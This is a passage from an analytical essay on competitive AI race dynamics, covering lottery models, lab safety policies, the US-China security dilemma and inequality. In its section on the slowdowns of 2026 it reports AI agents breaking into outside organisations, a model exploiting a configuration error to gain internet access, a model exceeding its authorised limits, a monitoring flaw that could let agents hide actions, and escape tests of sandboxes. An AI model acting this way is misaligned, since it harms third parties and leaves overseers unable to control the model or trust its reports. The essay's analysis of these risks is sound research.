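The lottery suggests a reason for the reversal. When every firm has more resources, somebody is more likely to reach AGI, whatever any one firm does. With two firms, each gains on average from AGI, so each hurries partly to make sure that it arrives at all. This matters less when AGI will probably arrive anyway, so they put a larger share of their resources into safety. With six firms, each loses on average, and the fear of bringing AGI about holds them back a little. Holding back protects them less when their rivals' spending makes AGI likely regardless, so they put a larger share into speed.

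A change that makes AGI safer can still increase the overall danger by making AGI more likely. Doubling the resources of two firms lowers the chance of disaster, if AGI arrives, from 22.7 to 21.9 percent. But it raises the chance that AGI arrives from 58 to 72 percent, so the overall chance of disaster rises from about 13 to 16 percent. Whether the extra resources help therefore depends partly on whether someone would eventually build AGI without them.

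### The four policies

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, regulation of resources, commitment devices and cautious public entry can improve welfare in some environments.

The effects of consolidation and of resources depend on each other. A cap on computing power would slow AGI in any market, but where there are few firms it would also lead them to put a smaller share of their resources into safety. Dziuda prefers to limit the number of competitors and then give the remaining ones enough support to pursue both safety and new capabilities. In the lottery, merging six firms into two cuts the risk from 27.4 to 22.7 percent, and doubling the two firms' resources lowers it only slightly further, to 21.9 percent.

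Voters might find it odd to shut out most AI companies and then subsidise the rest. Consolidation could also happen for reasons other than safety. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Consolidation could also do serious political harm. The economist Roger Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, fears that AI's productivity gains could concentrate global power in a way that undermines political institutions. The lottery leaves out these problems.

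According to the Harris School account, a firm that could convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety should lead its competitors to slow down as well, and all of them might end up better off. If one of two firms in the lottery can prove that it will spend only 20 percent of its resources on speed instead of 22.7, its rival does best by spending 22.2 percent. The first firm's expected payoff rises from 9.2 to 9.3, while its rival's rises from 9.2 to 11.0, so most of the benefit goes to the firm that promised nothing. A rule holding both firms to 12.2 percent would give each an expected payoff of 13.4 and nearly halve the danger.

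*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds the same contrast in a more detailed model of how safety research accumulates. When one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way, so risk falls by less than it would if every lab slowed to that pace. The paper applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, so in the model each lab gains as much from hurrying as it did before.

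Firms therefore have a selfish reason to want binding rules. Bueno de Mesquita says companies may call for regulation because shared constraints reduce the pressure to keep pace with rivals. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

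*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, is more critical of the same incentive. It argues that the rules Amodei called for in September would protect established companies like his own, because newcomers could not afford to comply. It also complains that the outside evaluators he favours have ties to Anthropic. The rules could protect incumbents and still be justified, because if fewer developers are safer, keeping newcomers out is one way the rules would work. But since incumbents could benefit, the public should not rely on them to say how strict the rules should be.

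Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government-backed project that puts safety ahead of speed can make the race to AGI safer, even though adding a competitor would ordinarily make it more dangerous. The project can offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to behave more cautiously. This benefit depends on the project staying cautious. If a government set one up to beat a foreign rival, it would only be adding another competitor to the race.

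### Few rivals or equal rivals

One complaint about concentrated wealth is that it lets a handful of companies decide how much danger everyone else must accept. Breaking up the largest laboratories, or giving newcomers cheap computing power, would let more people make that decision. If the NBER paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is right, it would also make the race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had also found that more teams usually meant more danger. This is a serious objection for people who see rivalry and inequality as parts of the same problem, because the obvious way to reduce inequality would make the rivalry worse.

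Other recent models mostly give the same result. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adding labs gives each lab more reason to race when the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on the number of labs. If instead each lab brings its own fixed hazard, each may slow down a little, but total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates. In its main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to suit the labs would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 percent.

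These figures are illustrations. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the paper sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs put half of their computing power into research. The finding that such fast racing requires a strong contest follows from that choice. The paper is more useful for separating two causes of haste. Labs hurry both because they might lose the prize and because each bears only part of the danger it adds. Averaged over the order in which the paper removes the two causes, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and for 44 percent when it is 25 percent.

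A single developer would have no rival to beat, but it would still ignore the harm to everyone outside the company when deciding how far to go. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing a technology. If each firm can immediately see the other's decision, the technology always goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it. The last firm still working has at least as strong a reason to continue as a monopolist would, because its rival's technology makes each further advance worth more to it. But a monopolist stops only when the proportional gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. It would continue, for example, if another month of development would raise its profits by 2 percent and carry a 1 percent risk of ending everything.

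Similarly, the single firm in the lottery accepts a 16.7 percent risk because it would lose only as much in a disaster as the prize is worth. If it had to count a loss ten times as large as the prize, it would accept only about 4 percent. Merging every developer into one would therefore remove the rivalry without making the remaining firm as careful as the public would want, and it would also create the danger of concentrated power.

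The number of developers matters less than how many of them could plausibly win. Many small laboratories that could not catch up might add little danger, while two close rivals could be dangerous even with no other developers. A race with a clear leader falls between a monopoly and a race among equals, and the lead makes it safer only if the rivals are too far behind to gain by taking more risks.

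Perfect equality could even be safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capabilities discoveries immediately, so no lab can get ahead. Each lab's research also advances everyone's technology, so each lab bears all of the hazard that its research adds. The labs therefore slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. Real open-source releases come late and leave some research private, and foreign rivals can use them too. But the result means that equality does not always make a race worse. It does so when any rival could get ahead by hurrying.

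Competition also does not always make companies hurry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a possibly unsafe system now or test it privately and release it later. An early release shows everyone whether the technology is safe. If private testing is poor and the two systems are alike, each firm may wait for the other to go first, so that fewer firms release early than would maximise their joint profit. If being first is more valuable and private testing is good, both may release too early. The paper assumes, however, that a company can withdraw a system that proves unsafe. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but an unaligned superintelligence would resist withdrawal, and no one would survive to use what its release had revealed.

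### Competing on safety

Rivalry might be less dangerous if companies could win customers by being safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that first-mover advantages raise spending on research in general, which can lead to too much or too little safety research, depending on how well it pays compared with other research.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, argues that companies' commercial strategies may create more or less demand for safety and security. For example, a company that sells mainly to hospitals and banks might lose its best customers after one serious failure. A company whose value rests on investors' hopes of AGI might lose more from announcing a six-month delay than from such a failure.

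Anthropic's history gives the idea some support. Amodei left OpenAI to found it as a more safety-focused alternative, and it has become one of the largest developers, so its reputation for care evidently did not prevent its growth. But it also added another developer to the race, which, according to the NBER paper, makes everyone else hurry more unless the newcomer is unusually cautious. A company that competes on safety must still stay near the front to have any influence.

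Customers can reward only the care they can see, which leaves out most work on rare catastrophes. If a company spent a year testing whether its system would keep the same goals once it was powerful enough to resist correction, and found that it would, the company would have nothing to show customers. Tests for dangerous capabilities are closer to this kind of work than anything customers see. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a growing number of reports that leading companies have rushed these tests as evidence that firms neglect catastrophic risks.

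Liability could make up for some of what customers cannot see. Choi and colleagues find that a company's interest in when to release a system matches society's if the company pays for the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. If customers gain three times as much from a system as the company earns, the company should pay for a quarter of the harm. Full liability would make it too cautious, because it would pay for all of the harm while receiving only part of the benefit. This works only if the company still exists after the disaster and can pay.

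### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

In the lottery, both parts of the promise lower the risk. If one of two firms stops, the remaining firm's risk falls from 22.7 to 19.4 percent. If the firm that stops also hands over its resources, the risk falls to 16.7 percent. One company's withdrawal would help most when few others remain in the race. Going from six equal firms to five with the same total resources lowers the risk only from 27.4 to 26.9 percent.

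To keep its Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and help it, OpenAI would have to conclude that the rival was ahead, close to AGI and careful enough to deserve help. OpenAI would have to make these judgements when it had the most to lose, and each would be open to dispute. Several laboratories might be close to AGI at once, and the Charter gives no rule for choosing between them. OpenAI's investors would have to accept that the rival might build AGI first, and the rival would have to accept the help. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective, which gives it a reason to keep competing until the conditions for helping a rival are unmistakably met.

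The promise is therefore a weak commitment for now. It can slow a race in advance only if rivals believe that OpenAI will keep it, but the clause specifies no judge, deadline or penalty, and no outsider can establish that the condition has been met or compel OpenAI to act. Amodei's September 2026 proposal to regulate all American frontier companies together avoids this difficulty, because no company would have to decide that a competitor deserved to win.

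## Whether companies and states behave as the argument predicts

The argument predicts that developers will take less care than they would like when rivals are close, and will promise more care only if their rivals do the same. Public statements are weak evidence either way, because a company that calls for caution may mean it or may want rules that slow its competitors. A company's actions are stronger evidence when they require it to give something up. The argument predicts that a developer will rarely slow down alone while its rivals keep working and no law makes it stop. A developer's call for everyone to slow down together is consistent with the argument, which already assumes that each rival would prefer this.

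In 2026, companies and states sometimes behaved as the argument predicts and sometimes did not. Rivalry is only one possible explanation for their conduct, because companies also care about the law, their reputation and the risk of an accident.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this promise in February 2026.

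The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Its reasoning resembles the two-developer example, but the company also claims that the world is less safe when a careful company falls behind. Any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals could make the same argument.

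An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is about to | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
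| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | To delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close and at least one of them is careless | Nothing (the appendix has no entry for this case) |

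The table is close to what game theorists would predict. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader can take more care without losing the race the further ahead it is, and in a coordination game each side does best by matching the other. Anthropic has retained its promise for the two situations in which being careful would set it back least. It has made no promise for a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation the argument is about.

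Anthropic also cites competition as the reason it eased its safety restrictions. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But a company that found its pledge inconvenient for other reasons would also have a motive to blame its competitors. Anthropic itself gives one such reason, saying it had found lists of required controls too rigid for future models whose capabilities nobody can specify in advance.

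Legal requirements are a less likely explanation. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. That requirement gives them a reason to promise less, but Anthropic says it handles the act's requirements in separate documents.

The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and the company aims to have outsiders review these reports. In a post about the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, but requiring a company to explain its decisions is still weaker than requiring it to stop.

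Anthropic withdrew its original pledge after 29 months, without having broken it and before a careless rival had tested it. Its board could do so because the policy was voluntary. A rival deciding whether to trust such a promise would have to allow for the chance that it will be withdrawn. The version of the policy dated 8 July 2026 still has the appendix on competitors.

### OpenAI's clause on its rivals

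OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for models with "High" dangerous capabilities, and during development too for models with "Critical" ones. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other company, which OpenAI says will avoid a race to the bottom.

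The clause makes most sense for misuse. If terrorists can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, a second unprotected model adds little danger. The clause makes much less sense for a system that might escape control. Suppose a rival's system has a 10 percent chance of escaping and OpenAI's, without safeguards, has an independent 10 percent chance. The chance that at least one escapes is then 19 percent, nearly double. The condition about overall risk should therefore stop OpenAI from using the clause for loss of control, the case that matters most to this argument, though the clause doesn't distinguish the two dangers.

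OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other company ties its minimum standard to the least careful developer. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 out of 10 and a rival's scored 3, OpenAI could lower its own to 4. Two companies with the same clause could not keep lowering their standards in response to each other, because each would have to stay above the other, but a single careless company could lead both to lower theirs.

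The clause is evidence that OpenAI expected rivals to put pressure on its standards, but not that it has lowered them. Rivals' conduct can also affect ordinary decisions. OpenAI's internal safety advisers consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI slowed its own work twice in 2026, both times citing safety. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, a swarm of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, cites this incident and early evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause some training and that the evidence about Astra led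 it to tighten internal security. According to Axios, the pause lasted two weeks and affected the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release.

eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes this as a targeted slowdown, well short of a freeze. OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and internal activity, spread alignment training over more stages and tightened security where it trains and tests models.

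On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause lasted at most eleven days. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, says that the company moved training into offline environments and had its strongest models try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it has fixed.

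Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but on 22 October the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had therefore decided for itself when its precautions were good enough for it to resume.

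The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic slowed this work six months after dropping its pledge to pause, which shows that a company can still act cautiously without such a pledge.

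Fear of another accident explains the August pause well, because OpenAI had just learned that its agents could do real damage outside the laboratory. A voluntary rule that the company wrote in 2025 also required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, which gave it a reason to be cautious when doing so had become a major disadvantage.

Law probably mattered less. OpenAI has published a document explaining how its practices align with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But SB 53's largest penalty is $1 million per violation, a tiny fraction of what these companies spend on a single model.

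Concern for reputation is harder to separate from fear as a motive. Hugging Face, an outside company, had already made the attack on it public. According to Fortune, evidence emerged in early September that another swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it. This suggests that publicity had some influence on how OpenAI handled the other incidents. Either motive could explain the September pause. Reuters connects it to the model that reached the internet, while the Associated Press connects it to the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

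The company may have shelved the release for commercial reasons. Customers would notice and dislike an agent that ignored its limits, so holding it back could serve the company's interests as well as the public's. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that competition should produce this kind of care anyway.

These cases count against a crude version of the argument, in which no company ever slows down alone, but they are weaker evidence against the version in the models. In the model of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, rivals hold back a technology when its risk is high enough and go ahead when the risk falls. The slowdowns followed accidents and ended within weeks. OpenAI's research also continued during its slowdown. The company said publicly that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. A harder test of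 the argument would be a company that gave up months of progress because of a danger that had not yet caused an accident.

### Calls for others to slow down

Many people in the industry have asked for collective restraint. In July, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to pace AI development. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he wrote in a September essay that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had a shared set of safety standards.

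Dario Amodei's essay that month, "We Must Pace the Frontier", called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Neither company committed to slowing down unilaterally. A company loses little by admitting evaluators if its rivals refuse to, but it could lose the race by slowing down alone.

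OpenAI says in *Pacing our model development* that it has asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing. The rule would also bind OpenAI's competitors, and it would cover the stage at which OpenAI's own agents escaped.

### Expert ratings and a race experiment

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts on AI risk, who rated 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, they saw the others' answers and reasons and could revise their own. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 on a five-point scale of severity, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. The experts put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 percent (confidence interval 12.0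 to 21.6 percent), and expected it to fall to 7 percent if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The figure for competitive dynamics falls by more than half, and the figure for power centralisation by about two fifths. The experts may have thought that ordinary policy could do more about racing than about concentrated power. The survey can't confirm this, because the experts might have imagined different policies or expected some measures to happen anyway.

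A catastrophe in the survey means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a comparable social harm, so most of the 16.6 percent need not involve a superintelligence. Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, and just 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. Specialists who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and forecasting research has found that experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. The experts also answered before Anthropic's rewrite and the incidents of 2026.

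The two-company experiment described earlier tests behaviour more directly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that falling behind led players to choose less safe development. This fits the prediction of Stafford and colleagues that a capable laggard has the strongest reason to gamble. The result supports the claim that people respond to these incentives. But the players risked only their earnings and did not answer to investors, regulators or worried staff, so the experiment cannot establish how strongly the incentives act on a real laboratory.

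### The security dilemma

Competition between states could produce the same neglect for a different reason. Scholars of international relations speak of a security dilemma when the steps that one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, so that they respond and everyone ends up less secure. Applied to AI, it could go like this:

1. The United States speeds up its AI programme because it fears that China could build a superintelligence first. Its aim may be purely defensive.
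2. China cannot be sure of that aim. It can count missiles, but it cannot count AI capability in the same way, and a system that finds flaws in a bank's software can find them in a military network.
3. Guessing wrong would be far worse in one direction. If China held back and the United States was seeking dominance, China might never catch up, so it speeds up as a precaution.
4. The United States takes this as confirmation of its original fear and speeds up again.
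5. Both now have better grounds for fear than they had at the start, and less time for work on alignment.

Neither government has to be aggressive for this to happen. Two companies in the same position could sign a contract that a court would enforce, or a regulator could give both the same rules.

No court can enforce an agreement between two great powers. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved consent, and it has no police. In 1986 it ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully in supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it used its Security Council veto, which China also has, to block a resolution calling on it to comply.

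A treaty between states works only while each side prefers keeping it to breaking it, which usually means that each expects the other to detect cheating and respond. AI makes both detection and response harder. Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will probably let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so inspectors could not rely on watching large data centres. A response might also come too late. A state that secretly built extra missiles in the Cold War would still have faced the other side's arsenal, but a state that secretly built a superintelligence might have nothing left to fear from its rival.

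Rendall and colleagues note that AI could also help with the problem it creates, by helping to monitor arms agreements and perhaps even letting states make binding commitments. These benefits would arrive with very capable systems, so they might come after the time when states most needed them.

### Three dangers of a race between states

Rendall and colleagues argue that an American race to superintelligence would risk defeat, war and the loss of human control. Defeat is the simplest risk, since at most one side can win and that side might not be the United States.

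A race could cause war by speeding up the automation of weapons and leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. It might also tempt weaker nuclear powers to let machines decide on a launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. And because AI capability is hard to measure, both sides might go to war believing they would win.

A state might even attack because it expected to fall permanently behind. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about predicting this, because governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might fail to stop a programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Much of the world's supply of advanced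 chips is made in Taiwan, and China and the United States already risk conflict over the island's status.

A government that thinks superintelligence is fiction is less likely to start a preventive war over it, but won't spend much on controlling it, which makes a loss of control more likely. A race would also encourage secrecy and discourage the two countries from working together on safety.

When many groups can build something dangerous, the outcome may depend on the least cautious of them, a problem Rendall and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten groups each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a system is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40 percent. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety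 concerns.

Leaders could also race knowing the risk. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare the problem to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who found falling behind a rival unacceptable might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. In the models, this attitude corresponds to very high enmity.

### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the race their argument warns about has begun. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology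 companies, which have privileged information and a commercial interest in the policies that fear of China would justify.

The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Yet the government has since loosened its export controls several times and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that superintelligence would decide the future of the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy such chips.

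Public conduct is imperfect evidence, because a state could keep a serious programme secret. The argument about states also has some force even if China is not racing. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. If the belief that China is racing weakens American safety rules, the damage is the same whether or not the belief is true. The belief could also become true, since China may feel compelled to race once it thinks the United States is racing.

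The argument describes companies better than states. The companies are clearly competing, and they say that competition limits how much care they can promise. There is better evidence that the two governments fear a race than that they are in one.

### The case for keeping a lead

Some people accept the danger of an unaligned superintelligence and conclude that the United States should race harder. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 for a lead that would leave time for alignment. He thought the lead would also let the United States negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength, and he feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never fall.

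Amodei made a related proposal in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that year. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain an advantage, perhaps only temporarily, by securing its chip supply and limiting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition could then use its military superiority as a threat and offer a share of AI's benefits as an inducement.

A lead in developing AI allows more care, but whoever holds the lead must still choose to take it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present American government would. They add that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home.

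The plan also has a timing problem. A state that hurried to build a lead has to slow down to use it, and at every point its leaders will hear that the rival is closer than it looks. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead has the same weakness, because it lapses once the company stops believing its lead is significant. Espionage could shrink a lead without the leading state or company knowing.

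China would also react. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner seemed to expect the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then to intimidate or disarm China with acceptable losses. A Chinese leader who believed the United States would follow this plan would have strong reason to speed up China's own program or strike first.

Katzke and Futerman raise the same objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. The more decisive the military power a rival expects from superintelligence, the stronger its motive to attack before anyone finishes building it. Unilateral restraint is arguably just as dangerous, since holding back would not protect the United States from a China determined to win, so their case depends on an agreement that both sides can check.

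### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Axios and Reuters reported the agreement. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcement set no limit on the speed of development, and days earlier Trump had been playing down calls for a slowdown.

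If the two states face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, and not a prisoner's dilemma, talks could matter even without binding terms. A working channel for reporting incidents might make each side more confident that the other would hold back, especially if one side used it to report its own embarrassing failure.

Some cooperation would be useful even if neither side trusted the other to slow down. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share alignment methods with its rivals. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest inviting Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as a first step.

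Shared methods might lead a government to deploy a system it had been holding back as too risky. Stafford and colleagues warn about this kind of risk compensation. The Cold War example is still encouraging, because the two sides could share the devices without first agreeing to reduce their arsenals.

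## How concentrated wealth is said to raise the risk

Two companies racing for the same prize would have reason to hurry even in a very equal society. Premise 4 is that concentrated wealth makes them hurry more. It could raise the stakes, limit the race to those who can pay for it, give the rich influence over the rules, or weaken the trust that a society needs to restrain its developers. These routes involve different people's money, so a tax on high incomes, for example, might improve public trust without changing any company's budget for data centres.

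### Winning for good

In models of an AI race, the danger grows with enmity, which is how much worse it is for a team to come second than to win. The difference could become very large if AI made today's inequality permanent, because the race would then be the last chance to move up.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because saving by the rich raised wages. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich bought more hammers, each one earned less and workers' hands became more valuable. In developed countries, the owners of capital have historically received only 20 to 40 percent of national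 income.

Full automation would remove this check. Robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were, and the owners' share of income would rise towards 100 percent. Incomes would then be about as unequal as ownership is now. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures:

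| What the coefficient measures | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| American incomes before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Incomes in South Africa in 2014, the highest national figure on record | 0.63 |
| American wealth | 0.75 |
| American ownership of public company shares | well over 0.9 |

If all Americans owned the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and the poorer half hold about half of their wealth in housing, which would gain little from automation. Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel think the coefficient might settle at about 0.95. If the rich kept saving at higher rates and earning higher returns, it would continue to rise. Some of the best investments are also closed to ordinary savers, and private companies' share of American corporate capital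 has grown from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises, then criticises, a similar argument that starts from the opposite assumption about returns. If everybody had an equally good AI investment adviser, all fortunes would grow at the same rate, and the distribution of wealth would stay roughly as it was when AI took over the work. Nobody could get ahead by founding a company, because AI would do that better too. The last few years before this point would matter a great deal, since shares in AI companies might rise far faster than anything else.

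Lasting inequality makes the race more dangerous only if people hurry because of it. The two-developer example shows how they might. With a prize of 100 and a disaster in which each developer loses a further 200, each does best by being Careful if the other is. If the prize rises to 1,000 and the loss stays at 200, each does best by hurrying whatever the other does. The loss would have to exceed about 1,111 to make care worthwhile.

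The loss from a disaster might be more than 200, though. A founder who expected to live in luxury for centuries would lose more by dying, and so would a losing rival who expected a comfortable share of a much richer world. Inequality among people would also last only if people kept control, because an unaligned superintelligence would have no reason to honour anyone's shares.

How each person has invested also matters. Someone who owns shares in every leading laboratory gains from AI but has no reason to care which laboratory wins. Such an investor might want the whole industry to move fast, but would not want one company to take extra risks to overtake another. In a half-serious discussion of how readers might join the future aristocracy, Astral Codex Ten recommends index funds, which spread money across the whole stock market. A company's founders and early employees gain the most from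 its victory because most of their wealth is in that company.

Many of those founders are already very rich, and more money may do little for them. Schmidt and Juijn cite research in which each doubling of household income raises life satisfaction by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. If this held at the very top, a hundredfold rise in income would add about two points. In another study they cite, day-to-day happiness stopped rising once household income reached about $70,000. By either measure, a billionaire should be reluctant to risk his life for a second fortune. But people also care about rank, and only one founder can be first. A founder who races for that reason would still race if winning couldn't make anyone richer.

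Some evidence suggests that investors care about how much they could earn. OpenAI used to cap its investors' profits at 100 times what they had put in, with the rest going to its non-profit arm. Astral Codex Ten quotes one investor who wanted to change this "so we're not capped on our upside". In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that gave its investors ordinary shares. This shows that they wanted a larger share of the profits if the company succeeded, but OpenAI might have developed AI just as fast with the cap in place.

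Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a newsletter reply to Trammell and Patel, accepts that the owners' share could rise a great deal but argues that it would reach 100 percent only under very special conditions. Either machines would have to replace people perfectly in every task, or capital would have to grow without limit. Unlimited growth requires the return on each additional machine always to cover its loss of value plus whatever savers demand for waiting, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year. Fast progress makes this harder, because next year's AI reduces the value of this year's. The owners' share might rise from 30 to 70 percent and stop there.

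A rise to 70 percent would still be a huge change. For the race, though, how quickly AI equipment becomes obsolete may matter more than the final percentage. If it goes out of date within a few years, a winner would have to keep investing to stay ahead, and the runner-up would have a better chance of catching up.

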